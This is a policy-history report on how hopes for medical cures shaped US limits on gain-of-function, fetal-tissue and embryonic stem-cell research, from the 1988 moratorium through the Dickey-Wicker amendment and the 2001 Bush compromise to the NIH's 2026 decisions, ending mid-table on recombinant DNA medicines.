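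Researchers disagree about how much research the ban will stop. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology as saying that it would "impede our ability as a nation" to address infectious threats. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, now at Stanford, as saying that its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". He had wanted tighter rules for more than a decade, so his doubts are harder to dismiss as a defense of his own research.

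The penalties may deter work that the definition doesn't prohibit. Researchers who break the rules, or who fail to recognize and report that their work has become prohibited, can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. During the earlier pause, a Gryphon employee told the NSABB that many scientists had stopped work without knowing whether the policy covered it. The penalties give scientists a stronger reason to do so now.

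NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until agencies have issued guidance and set up the independent board. The board was due by October 18, 2026, and the guidance by November 17, though another passage allows agencies 180 days for the guidance, until mid-January 2027. The projects stay on hold even if these deadlines pass, because the suspension, like the one in 2014, lasts until officials finish the required work. The tuberculosis researchers have already waited much longer than the MERS researchers did.

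Privately funded work remains legal, although institutions that receive federal life-science money must report any such research to the government.

### How lasting was the medical argument's success?

The government has changed its treatment of medical benefits with almost every new policy:

| Policy | How a medical benefit could help a project |
|---|---|
| 2014 pause | The head of an agency could make an exception for urgent work |
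| 2017 framework | Reviewers weighed benefits against risks for each project |
| 2024 policy | Countermeasure work, such as antiviral testing, fell outside the review |
| 2025 suspension | The NIH accepted no requests for exceptions |
| 2026 policy | Officials weigh countermeasures when deciding whether the ban applies, and can speed up reviews in emergencies |

The medical case for the research did not obviously weaken between 2017 and 2025. Scientists still needed animal models and drug-resistant viruses, and Covid-19 had shown how valuable a vaccine could be. But the pandemic made people more afraid of a lab escape, and a new administration gave that fear more weight. A promise of treatments can persuade officials to accept a small risk, but it is much less persuasive once they think the risk is large.

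Supporters of recombinant DNA research had more lasting success than defenders of gain-of-function research because people came to see their work as safe. Even NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which proposes replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines with rules for all biohazards, promises less red tape for low-risk research. Defenders of gain-of-function research could similarly reassure people about mouse-adapted viruses, but not about a flu virus designed to spread between mammals. The most useful medical work was often less alarming, so its benefits did little to protect the experiments that frightened people.

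The victory was also fragile because the 2017 framework and the policies after it were executive-branch decisions, which a new administration could replace without persuading Congress to repeal a law. A later administration could loosen the 2026 ban just as easily, and the White House science office must review it at least every four years.

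## How did hopes for cures shape the limits on fetal-tissue and embryo research up to 2001?

Hopes of treating Parkinson's disease won large majorities in Congress for fetal-tissue research, but not large enough to override a veto. The moratorium on federal funding ended only when Bill Clinton became president in 1993. The same hopes did less for embryo research. Congress barred federal funding for it in 1996. After scientists isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, government lawyers narrowed the ban by concluding that the cells did not meet its definition of an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for stem-cell research to cells that laboratories already had.

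### An objection to the source of the tissue

Opponents of fetal-tissue and embryo research objected to where the material came from, so no safety experiment could settle the dispute, and a successful treatment would not answer their objection. Hoke explains in *New Funds Possible For Embryo Research* that the groups behind the Reagan and Bush policies believed that human life begins at fertilization and that an embryo deserves much the same legal protection as a child.

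A moral dispute can end in rules if enough people accept a compromise. In 1974 Congress barred most research on living fetuses until a national commission had studied it. Cook-Deegan reports that the commissioners found more common ground once they looked at specific projects, and they recommended allowing most of the research under certain conditions. The government turned many of their recommendations into regulations.

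### The 1988 halt

Parkinson's disease destroys the brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical that helps control movement. The standard drug, levodopa, works less well as the disease advances. Animal experiments suggested that surgeons could replace the lost cells with fetal brain cells, which divide readily, adapt to new surroundings and are less likely than adult tissue to provoke rejection. By the mid-1980s doctors abroad had begun trying this in patients.

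In late 1987 NIH scientists asked to do the same with tissue from elective abortions. The NIH director, James Wyngaarden, could have approved the request himself, and some of his staff urged him to. But he referred it to the health department because he expected controversy, according to Childress's *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel*. On March 22, 1988, Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, declared a moratorium until outside advisers had answered ten questions, most of them about abortion.

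The moratorium was narrow. It did not cover tissue from miscarriages or stillbirths, or research that did not aim to treat patients (NIH, 1988). In 1987, the NIH had spent about $11.2 million on 116 fetal-tissue grants and contracts, and most of that work involved no transplants. Privately funded transplants also remained legal, and teams at Yale and the University of Colorado performed some in autumn 1988. So the government kept funding most fetal-tissue research but not the kind with the most direct promise for patients.

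### What the advisory panel found

The NIH appointed a 21-member panel under Arlin Adams, a retired Republican judge who opposed abortion. Just before its first meeting in September 1988, the White House leaked a draft order banning the transplants. Otis Bowen, the health secretary, said that unless the president ordered him to, he would impose no new limits before the advisers had finished.

The panel was more cautious about medical benefits than many later advocates. It found enough evidence from animal studies to justify human trials for Parkinson's disease and juvenile diabetes, but not for any other disease.

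On the moral question, its members voted 18 to 3 that federal support was "acceptable public policy" if researchers followed 12 guidelines, as Fletcher reports in *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics*. Some in the majority saw nothing wrong with abortion. Others thought it immoral but considered using the tissue a separate act, pointing out that surgeons transplant organs from murder victims without approving of murder.

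The guidelines were meant to keep abortion and tissue donation separate. A woman had to decide on an abortion before anyone raised the subject of donation, unless she asked about it. She could not choose who received the tissue, and nobody could pay her for it. Doctors could not delay an abortion or use a riskier method to get better tissue.

James Burtchaell, a theologian on the panel, thought this separation could not work in practice. He imagined a researcher who collects tissue from an abortionist every week and expresses disapproval each time, while planning to come back. Burtchaell thought this researcher had become a partner in the abortions, and that the government had too if the NIH paid for the research.

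David Bleich, a rabbi who also dissented, gave the medical argument more weight. He accepted a duty to save lives through transplants but thought it weaker here, because the benefits were uncertain and distant while the harm of additional abortions was certain and immediate. As Childress notes, his reasoning seems to leave room for a different answer if the treatment were proven. The research to prove it would have had to be done without federal money. Daniel Robinson, another dissenter, held that no medical benefit could redeem the wrong.

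In December 1988 the NIH director's advisory committee unanimously accepted the report and recommended lifting the moratorium. The Reagan administration left office the next month without acting on the recommendation.

### Why the government refused

On November 2, 1989, Louis Sullivan, the new health secretary, extended the moratorium indefinitely. He argued that the chance to help a patient would "tilt some already vulnerable women" toward abortion. He also doubted that clinics could separate the decision to donate from the decision to abort, because tissue spoils quickly and they might have to ask about donation before the abortion. He added that demand for tissue would grow if the treatment worked.

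Sullivan saw a larger medical benefit as an argument against the research as well as for it, because a treatment that saved lives would give women a better reason to donate. In the disputes over laboratory safety, a larger benefit had always counted in the research's favor.

His prediction that abortions would increase was a factual claim. The panel had found no evidence that donating tissue for research had increased abortions over the previous 30 years, though very little of that research had involved transplants, and neither side had good data on why women chose abortion. Better studies might have narrowed the disagreement. But James Mason, who had succeeded Windom, wrote that the department would oppose funding "if just one additional fetus were lost", and no realistic study could rule out a single additional abortion. Mason added that the potential benefits could not outweigh the abortions,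 however few there were.

In January 1990, 32 medical and educational organizations protested that the moratorium ignored "the suffering of millions of Americans". Representative Ted Weiss called it a ban in disguise. He said one of the department's lawyers had conceded that extending it indefinitely would be legally questionable unless officials adopted it as a formal rule, which would have required public comment.

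Judge Adams had given the panel a different reason to fund the work, one that did not depend on a cure. He warned that without federal money, researchers would go on using fetal tissue with no supervision.

### The 1992 bill and the veto

A bill to lift the moratorium failed in 1990. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *When Political Ideology Is Unhealthy* (1991), described a "remarkable political shift" in Congress since then and credited the medical profession, which had strongly denounced the policy. The House passed a new bill in July 1991, and the Senate passed its version in April 1992. The House approved the final text by 260 to 148 (Voteview, *102nd Congress > House > Vote 571*, 1992), and the Senate approved it by 85 to 12 on June 4.

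The most useful evidence of why members voted this way comes from an opponent, who had little reason to exaggerate the appeal of cures. Ryskind (1992), a lobbyist for an anti-abortion group, complained in *Fatal Tissue* that supporters had been surprisingly successful in presenting the bill as a question of health and had won over many members who usually voted her way. One was Senator Strom Thurmond, who asked, "If this is going to help humanity, why not do it?"

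She gave other reasons too. Some members told her that their districts had been redrawn and they could not risk a controversial vote. The bill also reauthorized large parts of the NIH and expanded research on breast cancer, AIDS and women's health, so some of the 85 senators may have cared little about fetal tissue.

President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill on June 23. In *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval*, Bush (1992) objected to its cost and to several administrative provisions, but his first specific complaint concerned fetal tissue. He did not dispute that transplants might help patients, but argued that transplants did not need tissue from abortions, because the halt applied to only "one source of tissue". In May he had ordered the creation of a tissue bank to collect material from miscarriages and ectopic pregnancies, in which an embryo implants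 outside the womb. He said medical experts had assured him that the bank would be enough.

Ryskind expected the bank to supply at least 2,000 usable sources a year, far more than researchers had ever transplanted. On June 24 the House voted 271 to 156 to override the veto, 14 votes short of the two-thirds it needed, and the bill died. The tissue bank probably helped Bush sustain the veto, since members could vote with him and still say that they supported research on Parkinson's disease. By late July, after the bill's defeat, an internal agency memo had concluded that the bank could not meet its goal.

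### What the medical argument added in 1993

Clinton lifted the moratorium on January 22, 1993, two days after his inauguration. In his order, *Memorandum on Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research* (Clinton, 1993), he gave only a medical reason. He wrote that the halt had "significantly hampered" possible treatments for Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and leukemia.

The election explains the timing better than medicine does. Clinton reversed several other abortion policies on the same day and publicly promised to free medicine from "anti-abortion politics". Support in Congress had not grown. The House voted 253 to 173 in March 1993, a smaller majority than the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House of Representatives*. Congress already had the votes to allow the research in 1992, and the main change was that the president no longer opposed it.

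The medical argument mattered more for how long the change would last. It had already persuaded members of Congress who usually opposed abortion, so Congress could quickly put Clinton's decision into law. The NIH Revitalization Act of June 1993 bars executive officials from imposing another such moratorium, with limited exceptions, so a later president could not simply reverse Clinton's order. The Act also turned the panel's main safeguards into legal requirements, so rules replaced the halt, as they had at Asilomar. NIH's *Report to Congress* (1999) describes the written statements the Act required from the donor, the doctor and the researcher, and the criminal penalties for buying or selling tissue.

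Politicians were meanwhile promising more than the evidence supported. The panel had found grounds for trials in two diseases. Clinton named four in January, and when he signed the new law in June, he added spinal cord injuries and Huntington's disease. Representative Dan Glickman told the House that fetal tissue would probably bring a cure for diabetes "sooner rather than later". Yet in 1992, according to Ryskind, Mason had said that nobody had tried fetal tissue in people with Alzheimer's.

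### The Dickey-Wicker amendment

The Guttmacher Institute notes that the 1993 law also opened the way to federal funding for research on embryos left over from in vitro fertilization. The law removed the requirement for review by an ethics board that had not existed since 1980.

The NIH moved slowly, partly because of an outcry in October 1993 over news that researchers at George Washington University had "cloned" a human embryo. It appointed a panel, which recommended in 1994 that the government fund some embryo research, including studies that would create embryos for research. Within hours of the NIH's advisory committee endorsing the panel's report, Clinton ruled out paying for the creation of embryos. He had accepted the medical case for fetal-tissue research less than two years earlier, so his refusal suggests that the case was harder to make for embryos.

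Republicans had won control of Congress a month before. In 1996 they added an amendment, named after Representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, to the bill that funds the health department. Kearl, in *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*, reprints the text, which denies federal money to two things:

- "the creation of a human embryo or embryos for research purposes"
- "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed", discarded, or knowingly exposed to more risk than federal rules allow for fetuses in the womb

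The amendment defines an embryo as an "organism" formed from human reproductive or other cells by fertilization, cloning or any other means. It does not cover private research, which remained legal.

The amendment applies only to the money in a single year's spending bill, so Congress has to renew it annually. Opponents tried and failed to remove it in July 1996, after debates in which one side invoked Nazi atrocities and the other the Flat Earth Society. It has since survived changes of party control. According to *Congressional Activity on hESC Research*, in BNA's Medical Research Law & Policy Report, the 2009 spending act that included it became law days after President Obama lifted the later limits on stem-cell funding. In 2020, *Wicker Leads 94 Pro-Life Legislators*, from the Office of Senator Roger Wicker, described it as nearly 25 years old and still in force.

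Opponents of the amendment could not point to a group of patients like those who had lobbied for fetal-tissue transplants. Before 1998 embryo research mainly promised to improve fertility treatment and the understanding of early development. These benefits were real, but someone like Thurmond was less likely to be moved by them than by a man who could no longer walk.

### Stem cells and the 1999 legal opinion

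That changed in November 1998, when two American teams announced that they had grown human cells capable of becoming almost any tissue. The Women's Congressional Policy Institute summarized the hope that doctors might replace diseased cells with healthy ones in people with juvenile diabetes or Parkinson's disease. John Gearhart's team at Johns Hopkins had taken its cells from aborted fetuses, a source that the 1993 law already allowed. James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin had destroyed leftover embryos to obtain its cells. Both teams had used private money.

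Harold Varmus, who directed the NIH, wanted to know whether the government could fund other scientists to work with Thomson's cells. In January 1999 he announced that the health department's general counsel, Harriet Rabb, had concluded that it could. Her reading worked like this:

1. The amendment forbids funding for research "in which" embryos are destroyed. Thomson's extraction of the cells was clearly research of that kind, so the government could not have paid for it.
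2. Once extracted, the cells keep dividing in a dish. Laboratories can ship them to other researchers for years without using another embryo.
3. The amendment defines an embryo as an organism. A stem cell is not one, because it could not develop into a human being even if a doctor placed it in a womb.
4. A researcher who receives the cells therefore has no embryo to destroy. The destruction happened earlier, in a different project with different funding.

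Rabb's answer narrowed the ban through a definition. The ban's wording stayed the same and nobody received an exception, but a whole field became eligible for federal money. Varmus asked the question because of the hope of cures. Rabb's reasoning relied on the wording of the amendment, and it would have been just as sound if the cells had no medical use.

The majority of the fetal-tissue panel had made much the same argument in 1988, when it separated the use of tissue from the abortion that supplied it. Opponents replied much as Burtchaell had. Wicker's office called the NIH's reasoning "fallacious", and CMDA, an association of Christian doctors and dentists, says that it departs from what Congress intended. They have a point about Congress's purpose, since the field could not exist unless someone destroyed embryos, and federal grants for using the cells would encourage laboratories to make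 more.

Congress's intent is hard to establish, though, because nobody had isolated the cells when it wrote the amendment. The phrase "research in which" more naturally describes a single project than all the work that led up to it. Congress could also have changed the wording once it knew how the department read it, but it kept renewing the same text. Rabb's reading was at least as plausible as the NIH's later decision that a pause on "SARS viruses" did not cover close relatives of SARS in bats.

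### Bush's compromise of August 9, 2001

The NIH issued guidelines for this research in 2000 but had funded none of it by the time George W. Bush took office in January 2001. As a candidate, Bush had opposed federal funding for stem-cell research that destroyed embryos.

In March the case for cures suffered a setback. Salon's *Controversial cell research takes a hit* (2001) reported "disastrous results" from a trial of fetal-tissue transplants in 40 people with Parkinson's disease. Hours later an anti-abortion group sued to stop federal funding of embryonic stem-cell research. The timing was a coincidence, but opponents used the trial to demand an end to both kinds of research. The trial was weak evidence against embryonic stem cells, because it used fetal tissue and nobody had yet tested embryonic stem cells in patients.

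Bush narrowed the funding plan instead of ending it. In his first televised address to the nation, on August 9, he announced that the government would pay for research on embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed that day. (A line is a population of cells grown from a single embryo.) The embryos also had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have consented without payment.

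Bush's cutoff date dealt with the weakest part of the 1999 reading. Under the Clinton guidelines, private laboratories could keep destroying embryos and federally funded scientists could then use the cells, so public money would create demand for more embryos. Under Bush's policy, lines from embryos destroyed after the cutoff were ineligible for federal funding. Sullivan had worried that success would increase the demand for fetal tissue, and the cutoff directly addressed the same worry about embryos.

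Hope for cures probably explains why Bush funded any embryonic stem cell research. His moral view gave him no reason to, and the Dickey-Wicker amendment allowed the funding without requiring it. But he limited the funding to existing cell lines, so the compromise's value to patients depended on how many lines there were and how good they were.

George W. Bush said there were more than 60 embryonic stem-cell lines, but only about 20 ever became available to researchers. Some of the rest failed to grow properly, and the owners of others did not or could not share them. His father had similarly told Congress in 1992 that a tissue bank could meet researchers' needs without tissue from abortions. Both presidents accepted the goal of a cure and promised enough material from sources they found acceptable, but in both cases there was less of it than they had said.

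## Why did the 2001 stem-cell limits last until 2009, and why does the embryo-research ban remain?

The limits lasted because President George W. Bush objected to destroying embryos whatever the medical benefit, and Congress never had the two-thirds majority needed to override his vetoes. Hopes for cures helped win ordinary majorities in both chambers for bills to loosen the limits, and Barack Obama lifted them soon after he became president in 2009. But neither those bills nor Obama's order allowed the government to pay for destroying embryos, so the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which forbids such funding, stayed in force. In 2026 the NIH stopped approving new stem-cell lines and stopped funding research on tissue from elective abortions.

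### Promises of cures in the 2004 election

By spring 2004 the government had cut its count of available stem-cell lines from 78 to about 20. Several members of Congress introduced bills to widen funding, and on April 28 more than 200 House members wrote to Bush asking him to relax his policy, according to NIH's *Human Embryonic Stem Cells Research*, an official history of the legislation. Patient groups had complained since 2001 that the policy was slowing research.

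Their best-known ally was Nancy Reagan, whose husband, the former president, had Alzheimer's disease. On May 8 she told a diabetes charity that "there are just so many diseases that can be cured, or at least helped". Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office quoted the speech three years later in *President Bush Sign the Stem Cell Research Bill into Law*. Ronald Reagan died on June 5, and her appeals received heavy coverage that summer. But stem cells were less likely to cure Alzheimer's than some other diseases. Alzheimer's damages many kinds of cell across the brain, whereas Parkinson's disease and type 1 diabetes each result largely from the loss of one kind, which doctors might hope to replace.

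Bush's Democratic opponent, John Kerry, promised to lift the limits. In October Kerry's running mate, John Edwards, told a rally that if Kerry won, people like the paralyzed actor Christopher Reeve would get up and walk again. Nobody had yet tested embryonic stem cells in a patient. Bush won the election and kept his policy. Most voters were probably thinking about other issues, so the result is weak evidence of their views on stem cells.

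### Two bills and two vetoes

The main bill, H.R. 810, kept Bush's conditions that the embryos be left over from fertility treatment and that donors not be paid. It dropped his cutoff date, so federally funded scientists could have used stem-cell lines made after August 9, 2001, but it would not have paid anyone to make new ones.

| Vote | For and against | Votes short of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
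| House passes H.R. 810, May 2005 | 238–194 | 50 |
| Senate passes H.R. 810, July 2006 | 63–37 | 4 |
| House tries to override the first veto, July 2006 | 235–193 | 51 |
| House passes H.R. 3, January 2007 | 253–174 | 32 |
| Senate passes S. 5, April 2007 | 63–34 | 2 |
| House passes S. 5, June 2007 | 247–176 | 35 |

Fifty House Republicans, including seven committee chairs, voted for the bill in 2005. The next day, Senator Tom Harkin said that Americans "cannot afford to wait any longer", according to PBS's *House Approves Stem Cell Bill; Senators Call for Action* (2005). Bill Frist, a heart surgeon who led the Senate's Republicans, broke with Bush and scheduled a vote.

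Before that vote, the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk was found to have fabricated his claims to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos, according to *Stem Cell Research*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson and Williams, 2009). The Senate passed H.R. 810 anyway. The bill did not cover cloned embryos, so the fraud was only weak evidence against it.

On July 19, 2006, Bush vetoed a stem-cell bill, the first veto of his presidency. His press secretary, Tony Snow, had already said that Bush would not accept "taking something that is living and making it dead for the purpose of research", according to The Scientist's *U.S. Senate approves stem cell bills*. A better chance of a cure would not have answered this objection. Public opinion did not change Bush's position either, although about six in ten Americans told Gallup that year that embryonic stem-cell research was morally acceptable.

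The House fell 51 votes short of overriding George W. Bush's veto. In 1992 it had come within 14 votes of overriding his father's veto of a fetal-tissue research bill. That bill also renewed popular NIH programs, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that promises of cures persuaded fewer members when the research destroyed embryos.

Republicans also offered an alternative, as they had with the tissue bank of 1992. This one was a bill requiring the NIH to fund ways of making similar cells without destroying embryos, which the NIH was already funding. The Senate passed it 100 to 0. Michael Castle, the Republican who sponsored H.R. 810, said that the alternative was meant to let opponents of his bill "say that they support stem cell research" (California Healthline's *Stem Cell Bill Vetoed*). The alternative won a majority in the House but failed because its backers had brought it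 up under a procedure that required two-thirds.

Democrats took control of Congress in January 2007 and tried again. In March the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, whom Bush had appointed, argued against the president's policy at a Senate hearing. He said he could not see how research could keep its momentum with the existing lines. He also said claims that adult stem cells had as much potential as embryonic ones "do not hold scientific water". Congress passed the new bill, and Bush vetoed it on June 20.

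Supporters in the Senate thought they were one vote short of an override, according to California Healthline's *Bush Vetoes Measure To Expand Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. The House was still 35 votes short, so one more senator would have made no difference, and neither chamber held an override vote. The day after the veto, a Senate committee tried to move Bush's cutoff date to June 15, 2007, through a spending bill, as Scientific American's *Bush Vetoes Stem Cell Bill; Lawmakers Offer New One* reported, but that change didn't become law either.

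### California's route around the limits

On the day Bush won reelection, 59% of California voters approved Proposition 71. It let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research over about ten years and set up an agency to distribute the money. The agency had to give priority to work the federal government would not fund. Robert Klein, a real-estate developer whose son had type 1 diabetes, led the campaign, and patients' groups supported it.

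The measure's text stated that about half of California's families had or would have a member with a serious condition that stem cells might treat or cure. It also predicted new jobs, lower health-care costs and royalties for the state, so a voter could have supported it without expecting a cure soon.

Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland and New Jersey set up their own programs. Johnson and Williams report that supporters wanted their states to remain competitive and keep scientists and companies from leaving. Private money also supported research. In March 2004 a Harvard laboratory announced 17 new stem-cell lines, which it had made with funding from a diabetes charity and other private sources.

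State funding increased the pressure on Washington but also made that pressure easier to resist. According to the NIH's legislative history, the states' actions put additional pressure on Congress. One Republican representative proposed letting states issue $30 billion in interest-free bonds for stem-cell research, with federal tax credits for buyers. Every state program also let members of Congress argue that the national government was losing control of an important field.

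But state money also gave the White House an answer to the charge that it was blocking cures. In JURIST's *Senate passes stem cell bill, setting stage for first Bush veto* (2006), Snow says that the research was legal and points to efforts in California and Massachusetts to pay for it. He adds that 85% of the world's embryonic stem-cell research in 2004 had used the lines Bush made eligible. That figure is weak evidence that those lines were adequate, since American scientists had a strong reason to use the only ones their government would fund.

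Lawsuits kept California from selling Proposition 71's bonds until 2007, so by the time of the first veto the measure had helped scientists less than its size suggests. The day after that veto, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican, lent the state's stem-cell agency $150 million. By 2009, laboratories around the world had made hundreds of lines that American scientists could not study with federal money. The limits therefore did not stop people from destroying embryos to make new lines, but American laboratories had to keep that work separate from anything the NIH paid for.

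California's stem-cell agency, which was inspired by the federal limits, continued after they ended in 2009. Voters approved another $5.5 billion for it in 2020, and Jensen (2026) writes in *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency* that it now covers gene therapy as well.

### Stem cells without embryos

Opponents had long argued that cures did not require embryos. David Prentice of the Family Research Council, a conservative group, helped compile a list of more than 70 diseases that adult stem cells could supposedly treat. In 2006 three critics replied in *Science* that only nine of the treatments had passed every required stage of testing and won federal approval. Prentice said the list recorded real benefits to patients, and accused the critics of pretending that embryonic cures were imminent. The critics were right that the list exaggerated, but embryonic stem cells had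 not yet produced any approved treatments.

Induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells that scientists reset to behave much like embryonic ones, gave opponents a much better argument. In June 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team at Kyoto University announced that it had made them from mouse cells by adding four genes. In November 2007 his team and another at the University of Wisconsin did the same with human skin cells. The new cells could also match a patient's genes, which might prevent the immune system from rejecting a transplant. In his State of the Union address in January 2008, Bush said that the discovery might help the country get past its arguments over embryos.

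Scientists replied that the government should fund both kinds of cell. Johnson and Williams give two of their reasons:

- Nobody knew whether the new cells shared all the properties of embryonic ones, and the only way to find out was to compare them.
- The teams had used retroviruses to insert the genes. These viruses can cause cancer, so doctors could not safely put the resulting cells into patients.

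The second problem was temporary, and researchers were already looking for safer methods. The first was a better reason to keep studying embryonic cells, but it did not establish how many new lines scientists needed. James Thomson, who led the Wisconsin team and had been the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, argued that the discovery had depended on years of research with those cells. Opponents could accept this and still say scientists should now stop using embryonic cells.

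Human induced pluripotent stem cells were not reported until after Bush had vetoed the bills of 2006 and 2007, so they cannot explain why those bills failed. They may have made a third attempt in 2008 less urgent, though it was already pointless because Bush was certain to veto it. They mainly changed what opponents of embryo research had to defend. Bush had asked patients to forgo a possible cure for moral reasons, whereas later officials could say that patients would lose nothing.

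### What Obama changed in 2009

Obama lifted the limits on March 9, 2009, less than two months after taking office. His order said the research might improve the understanding and treatment of many illnesses, and that presidential restrictions had held it back. He also signed a memorandum on protecting science from politics. In his speech that day, he was more careful than the 2004 campaign had been, saying he could not guarantee cures.

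The change of president explains the timing, as it did with fetal tissue in 1993. But the medical argument had already helped persuade both major candidates in the 2008 election, who had voted for the vetoed bills as senators. John McCain would therefore probably have loosened the limits too, though perhaps less than Obama did.

The NIH's July 2009 guidelines set conditions for embryos and donors similar to those in H.R. 810, and excluded lines from cloned embryos or embryos created for research. The NIH approved the first new lines that December.

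H.R. 810 would have required the government to support the research, whereas Obama's order only allowed it to. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2009 to put the policy into law so that a later president could not reverse it, but none passed.

### How the courts weighed the harm in *Sherley v. Sebelius*

In August 2009 opponents sued the government, arguing that the new policy broke the Dickey-Wicker amendment. Two of the plaintiffs, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, worked with adult stem cells and said that embryonic research would compete with theirs for NIH grants. A judge dismissed the case for lack of standing, but an appeals court ruled in 2010 that the extra competition gave Sherley and Deisher standing to sue.

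On August 23, 2010, Judge Royce Lamberth issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the funding while the case continued. He rejected the government's 1999 reading of the amendment, which treated making a cell line and later studying it as separate research. He thought both were part of the same research because studying the cells required destroying an embryo first. His reasoning would have blocked even the funding that Bush had allowed.

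Before issuing such an order, a judge considers who is likely to win the case and compares the harm each side would suffer. Lamberth found that Sherley and Deisher could lose grants, an injury that no later judgment could repair. He thought embryonic stem-cell researchers would suffer little, because the order would preserve the existing situation and would not affect private funding. He dismissed the harm to patients as speculative, since nobody could be sure the research would produce a treatment.

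The first finding, about researchers, is hard to accept because the government had funded embryonic stem-cell research since 2001, and ending that funding was a large change. Lamberth's finding about patients was stronger. Nobody could say which patients would miss a treatment because of an injunction lasting a year or two, and the research had still not produced a treatment, despite the great promises made for it in 2004.

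The appeals court suspended the injunction after 17 days and threw it out in April 2011 by two votes to one. The majority found the amendment ambiguous and the government's reading reasonable. It also noted that Congress had renewed the same words year after year, knowing how officials interpreted them. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, called the majority's reasoning "linguistic jujitsu".

The majority also reversed the finding on which side would suffer more harm. It thought the plaintiffs' losses were uncertain, because they had competed with embryonic research for years. But an injunction would certainly hurt scientists with NIH grants, who would lose staff and waste the time and equipment they had invested. Although the ruling favored the research, the majority relied on these immediate harms to laboratories and little on the hope of future cures.

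Lamberth then ruled for the government, as the appeals court's decision all but required. The appeals court upheld that judgment in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013.

### Why Congress kept the ban on destroying embryos

The court victory probably helped the Dickey-Wicker amendment survive. If Lamberth's reading had prevailed, all federally funded work on embryonic stem cells would have stopped, and patients' groups would have had an urgent reason to demand repeal. Instead, scientists could study hundreds of lines with federal money as long as somebody else paid to make them. The remaining restriction hindered them much less, so they had less reason to fight it.

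The amendment was also politically easier to keep than to remove. Congress renews it inside a large spending bill, so keeping it requires no separate vote. To remove it, members would have to support paying for the destruction of embryos with public money, which the sponsors of H.R. 810 had avoided asking for even when they had majorities in both chambers.

Supporters of the research now cite the ban as a reassurance. In April 2026 the International Society for Stem Cell Research told the NIH that the field was already under strong ethical oversight, partly because no federal money goes toward destroying embryos. The argument is a sensible way to protect the research scientists can already do, but it makes it harder for supporters to call the ban unreasonable.

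### The NIH's decisions of 2026

Fetal-tissue policy had already changed several times. The first Trump administration restricted funding in 2019. In 2020 an advisory board with many abortion opponents rejected almost every proposal it considered, and the Biden administration reversed the restrictions in 2021, according to Scientific American's *NIH ends fetal tissue research*. Under the second Trump administration, officials moved to stop renewing 17 grants. On January 22, 2026, the NIH stopped all funding for research that uses tissue from elective abortions. Existing grants continue, but researchers can't spend the money on experiments with the tissue. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that the policy doesn't apply to cell lines that laboratories made from fetal cells years ago.

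The 1993 law that bars another moratorium specifically protects research on transplanting fetal tissue into patients. Many of the projects in 2026 were laboratory studies of subjects such as HIV and early human development, so the law may not have protected them.

Bhattacharya (2026), in *NIH Announces Shift Away from Human Fetal Tissue Research*, gave practical reasons for the shift, saying that validated alternatives were increasingly available and that the NIH had supported only 77 fetal-tissue projects in fiscal year 2024. Jerome Zack, a microbiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, replied that some research had no good alternative and that the number of projects had fallen partly because of the earlier restrictions. That makes the decline poor evidence that scientists no longer need the tissue.

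The policy's terms suggest that the moral objection mattered more. Scientists may still use tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths, which is no more modern than tissue from abortions and usually works less well. HHS, the health department, also cited "the sanctity of human life" when it extended the ban to all its agencies on the day of an anti-abortion march. In October the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, adopted a similar ban that runs until October 2028 (Ertelt, 2026, *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research*).

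The NIH restricted embryonic stem cell research less severely. On January 23 it paused approval of new lines and asked whether other cells could replace embryonic stem cells. Scientists can still use the 503 lines it had already approved, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease. The NIH said it paused approvals because few laboratories were submitting new lines and it had last approved one in December 2023. It added that its spending on embryonic stem cells had leveled off since 2019 while spending on induced cells kept growing (NIH, 2026).

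This pause works like Bush's cutoff, allowing funding for existing lines and blocking it for new ones. It should do much less damage, since Bush left researchers with only about 20 lines. But the officials' argument has changed. Bush restricted the research despite its medical promise, whereas NIH (2026) says that other cells can now serve patients better, in an announcement headlined "NIH Proposes Embryonic Stem Cell Research Shift to Put Patients First".

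The ISSCR disputes this. It told the NIH that scientists need embryonic cells as a standard for judging induced ones, and that treatments made from embryonic cells had reached late-stage trials for Parkinson's disease and type 1 diabetes. It also said further restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", as quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. That is probably an overstatement, because a laboratory has more reason to make a new line if federally funded scientists will be able to use it, which is why Bush chose a cutoff date. But so few new lines reach the NIH that the pause is unlikely to save many embryos.

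The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) and three other Catholic groups also answered the NIH's request, and appealed to human dignity. Comments were due by April 24, 2026. By early December the NIH did not appear to have announced whether it would resume approving new lines.

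## Did the promised treatments arrive, and did the restrictions delay them?

Recombinant DNA research produced most of the medicines its supporters had named, starting with insulin in 1982. Gain-of-function research does not appear to have led to an approved treatment for MERS, but the mouse studies that the NIH excepted from the pause helped scientists test drugs and vaccine designs that they later used against Covid-19. Fetal-tissue transplants for Parkinson's disease had disappointing results in controlled trials. Treatments made from stem cells are now reaching patients, more than twenty years after the 2004 campaign promised them. The restrictions probably delayed some of this work, but usually by much less than their full length, because other obstacles were holding the treatments back.

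### Medicines from recombinant DNA

| Product | First US approval | What patients had before | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
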